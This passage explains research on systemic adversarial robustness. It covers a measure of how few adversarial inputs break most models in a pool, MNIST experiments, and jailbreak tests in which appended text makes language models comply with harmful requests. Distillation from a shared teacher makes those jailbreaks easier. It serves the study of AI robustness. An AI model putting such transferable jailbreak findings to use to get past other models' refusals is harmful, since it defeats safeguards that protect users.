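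Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues propose a measure that distinguishes these cases, called systemic adversarial robustness (SAR). For a pool of M models and one original input, it is

SAR = (1/M) × the fewest altered inputs that together break at least a share 1 − δ of the pool.

A model counts as broken if at least one of the inputs makes it fail, and δ is the share of models that the attacker is allowed to miss. With δ = 0, the two pools above have SAR values of 2/8 and 5/8. If no set of inputs within the perturbation budget breaks enough models, SAR is defined as 1.

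They first measured SAR on the three pools of 20 MNIST classifiers from the previous section. With changes of at most 0.05 per pixel, the pool that varied both architecture and training data had a much higher SAR than the other two, and its SAR stayed higher when larger changes were allowed.

Some of that advantage may come from the strength of the individual models rather than their variety. The classifiers with varied architectures averaged 99.2% accuracy, compared with 98.0% and 98.3% in the other pools. Most of them were convolutional networks, which may be harder to fool individually. A pool that the attacker cannot break has a SAR of 1, the same as a pool in which every model needs its own attack, so a high SAR can reflect strong models as well as varied ones.

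The researchers then trained the 20 varied classifiers further on 240,000 digits labelled by a single teacher network. Breaking 85% of the pool then took noticeably fewer attacks, although attacks on individual models succeeded about as often as before. This training seems to have made the models' weaknesses more alike without making each model weaker. The teacher was 99.5% accurate on MNIST, so most of its labels were probably correct, and training all 20 models on the same new digits with their true labels might have had much the same effect. In that case, the cause would be shared data rather than anything peculiar to the teacher.

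For language models, the researchers used 100 harmful requests and looked for text that would make models comply when added to a request. They tested two pools of models, one with eight models from five developers and the other with five Qwen models and one Llama model. They trained the models in each pool on reasoning text from DeepSeek-R1, and then on text from Claude Opus 4.6.

| Pool | Stage | Mean inputs needed to break every model | Divided by pool size |
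|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | Original | 5.41 | 0.68 |
| Eight models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 4.07 | 0.51 |
| Eight models | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well | 3.82 | 0.48 |
| Six models | Original | 3.26 | 0.54 |
| Six models | After DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 | 0.51 |
| Six models | After Claude Opus 4.6 as well | 1.73 | 0.29 |

Both pools became easier to break, the varied pool mostly with the first teacher and the Qwen-heavy pool mostly with the second. After both rounds of training, breaking half of the six models took about one input on average.

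These falls could occur without the models' weaknesses becoming more alike. If eight models each have an independent 50% chance of failing on any given attack, an attacker who tries one attack after another needs about 4.4 attacks on average to break all eight. If the chance rises to 60%, the attacker needs only about 3.5, although the failures are still independent. Training on a teacher's text could raise the chance of failure by weakening the models' refusals, which Angell and colleagues tried to prevent. The original models in the six-model pool had no safety training, so their later results may partly reflect a greater ability to give the detailed answers that count as harmful.

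A test on ten smaller models partly addresses this. Training on DeepSeek-R1's text reduced SAR by 15.0% at 85% coverage, while the models' average resistance to individual attacks fell by only 5.3%. SAR also started falling earlier in training. This suggests the weaknesses became more alike. However, the two percentages are not directly comparable, because the number of attacks needed does not change in proportion to individual resistance. A better baseline would keep each model's failure rate the same, shuffle which attacks it fails on, and count how many attacks the shuffled pool needs. Training each model on a different teacher would show whether sharing a teacher matters.

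The counts are estimates because finding the smallest set of attacks is impractical for large pools. The researchers instead used a greedy search, which looks for one input that breaks as many models as possible, sets those models aside, and repeats the search on the rest. This can miss the smallest set. Suppose one input breaks models 1, 2 and 3, another breaks 4, 5 and 6, and a third breaks 2, 3, 4 and 5. The greedy search picks the third input first because it breaks the most models, but then still needs the first two, which would have been enough on their own.

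Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues prove a limit on this kind of waste. If the true minimum is k, and each search finds an input that breaks at least a fraction α of the models that the best possible input would break, the greedy count is at most

(1 + ln(τ)/α) × k,

where τ is the number of models to be broken. For eight models and a perfect search (α = 1), the greedy count can be at most about three times the minimum. In practice nobody knows α, because that would require knowing about attacks that the search failed to find.

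A successful search gives only an upper limit on the number of inputs needed to break the pool, since a smaller set might also work. The estimate is therefore better for showing that a pool is vulnerable than for showing that it is diverse. Fewer than five separate attacks may have been enough to break the original eight models. Training on a common teacher could also have made good attacks easier to find without changing the smallest number needed.
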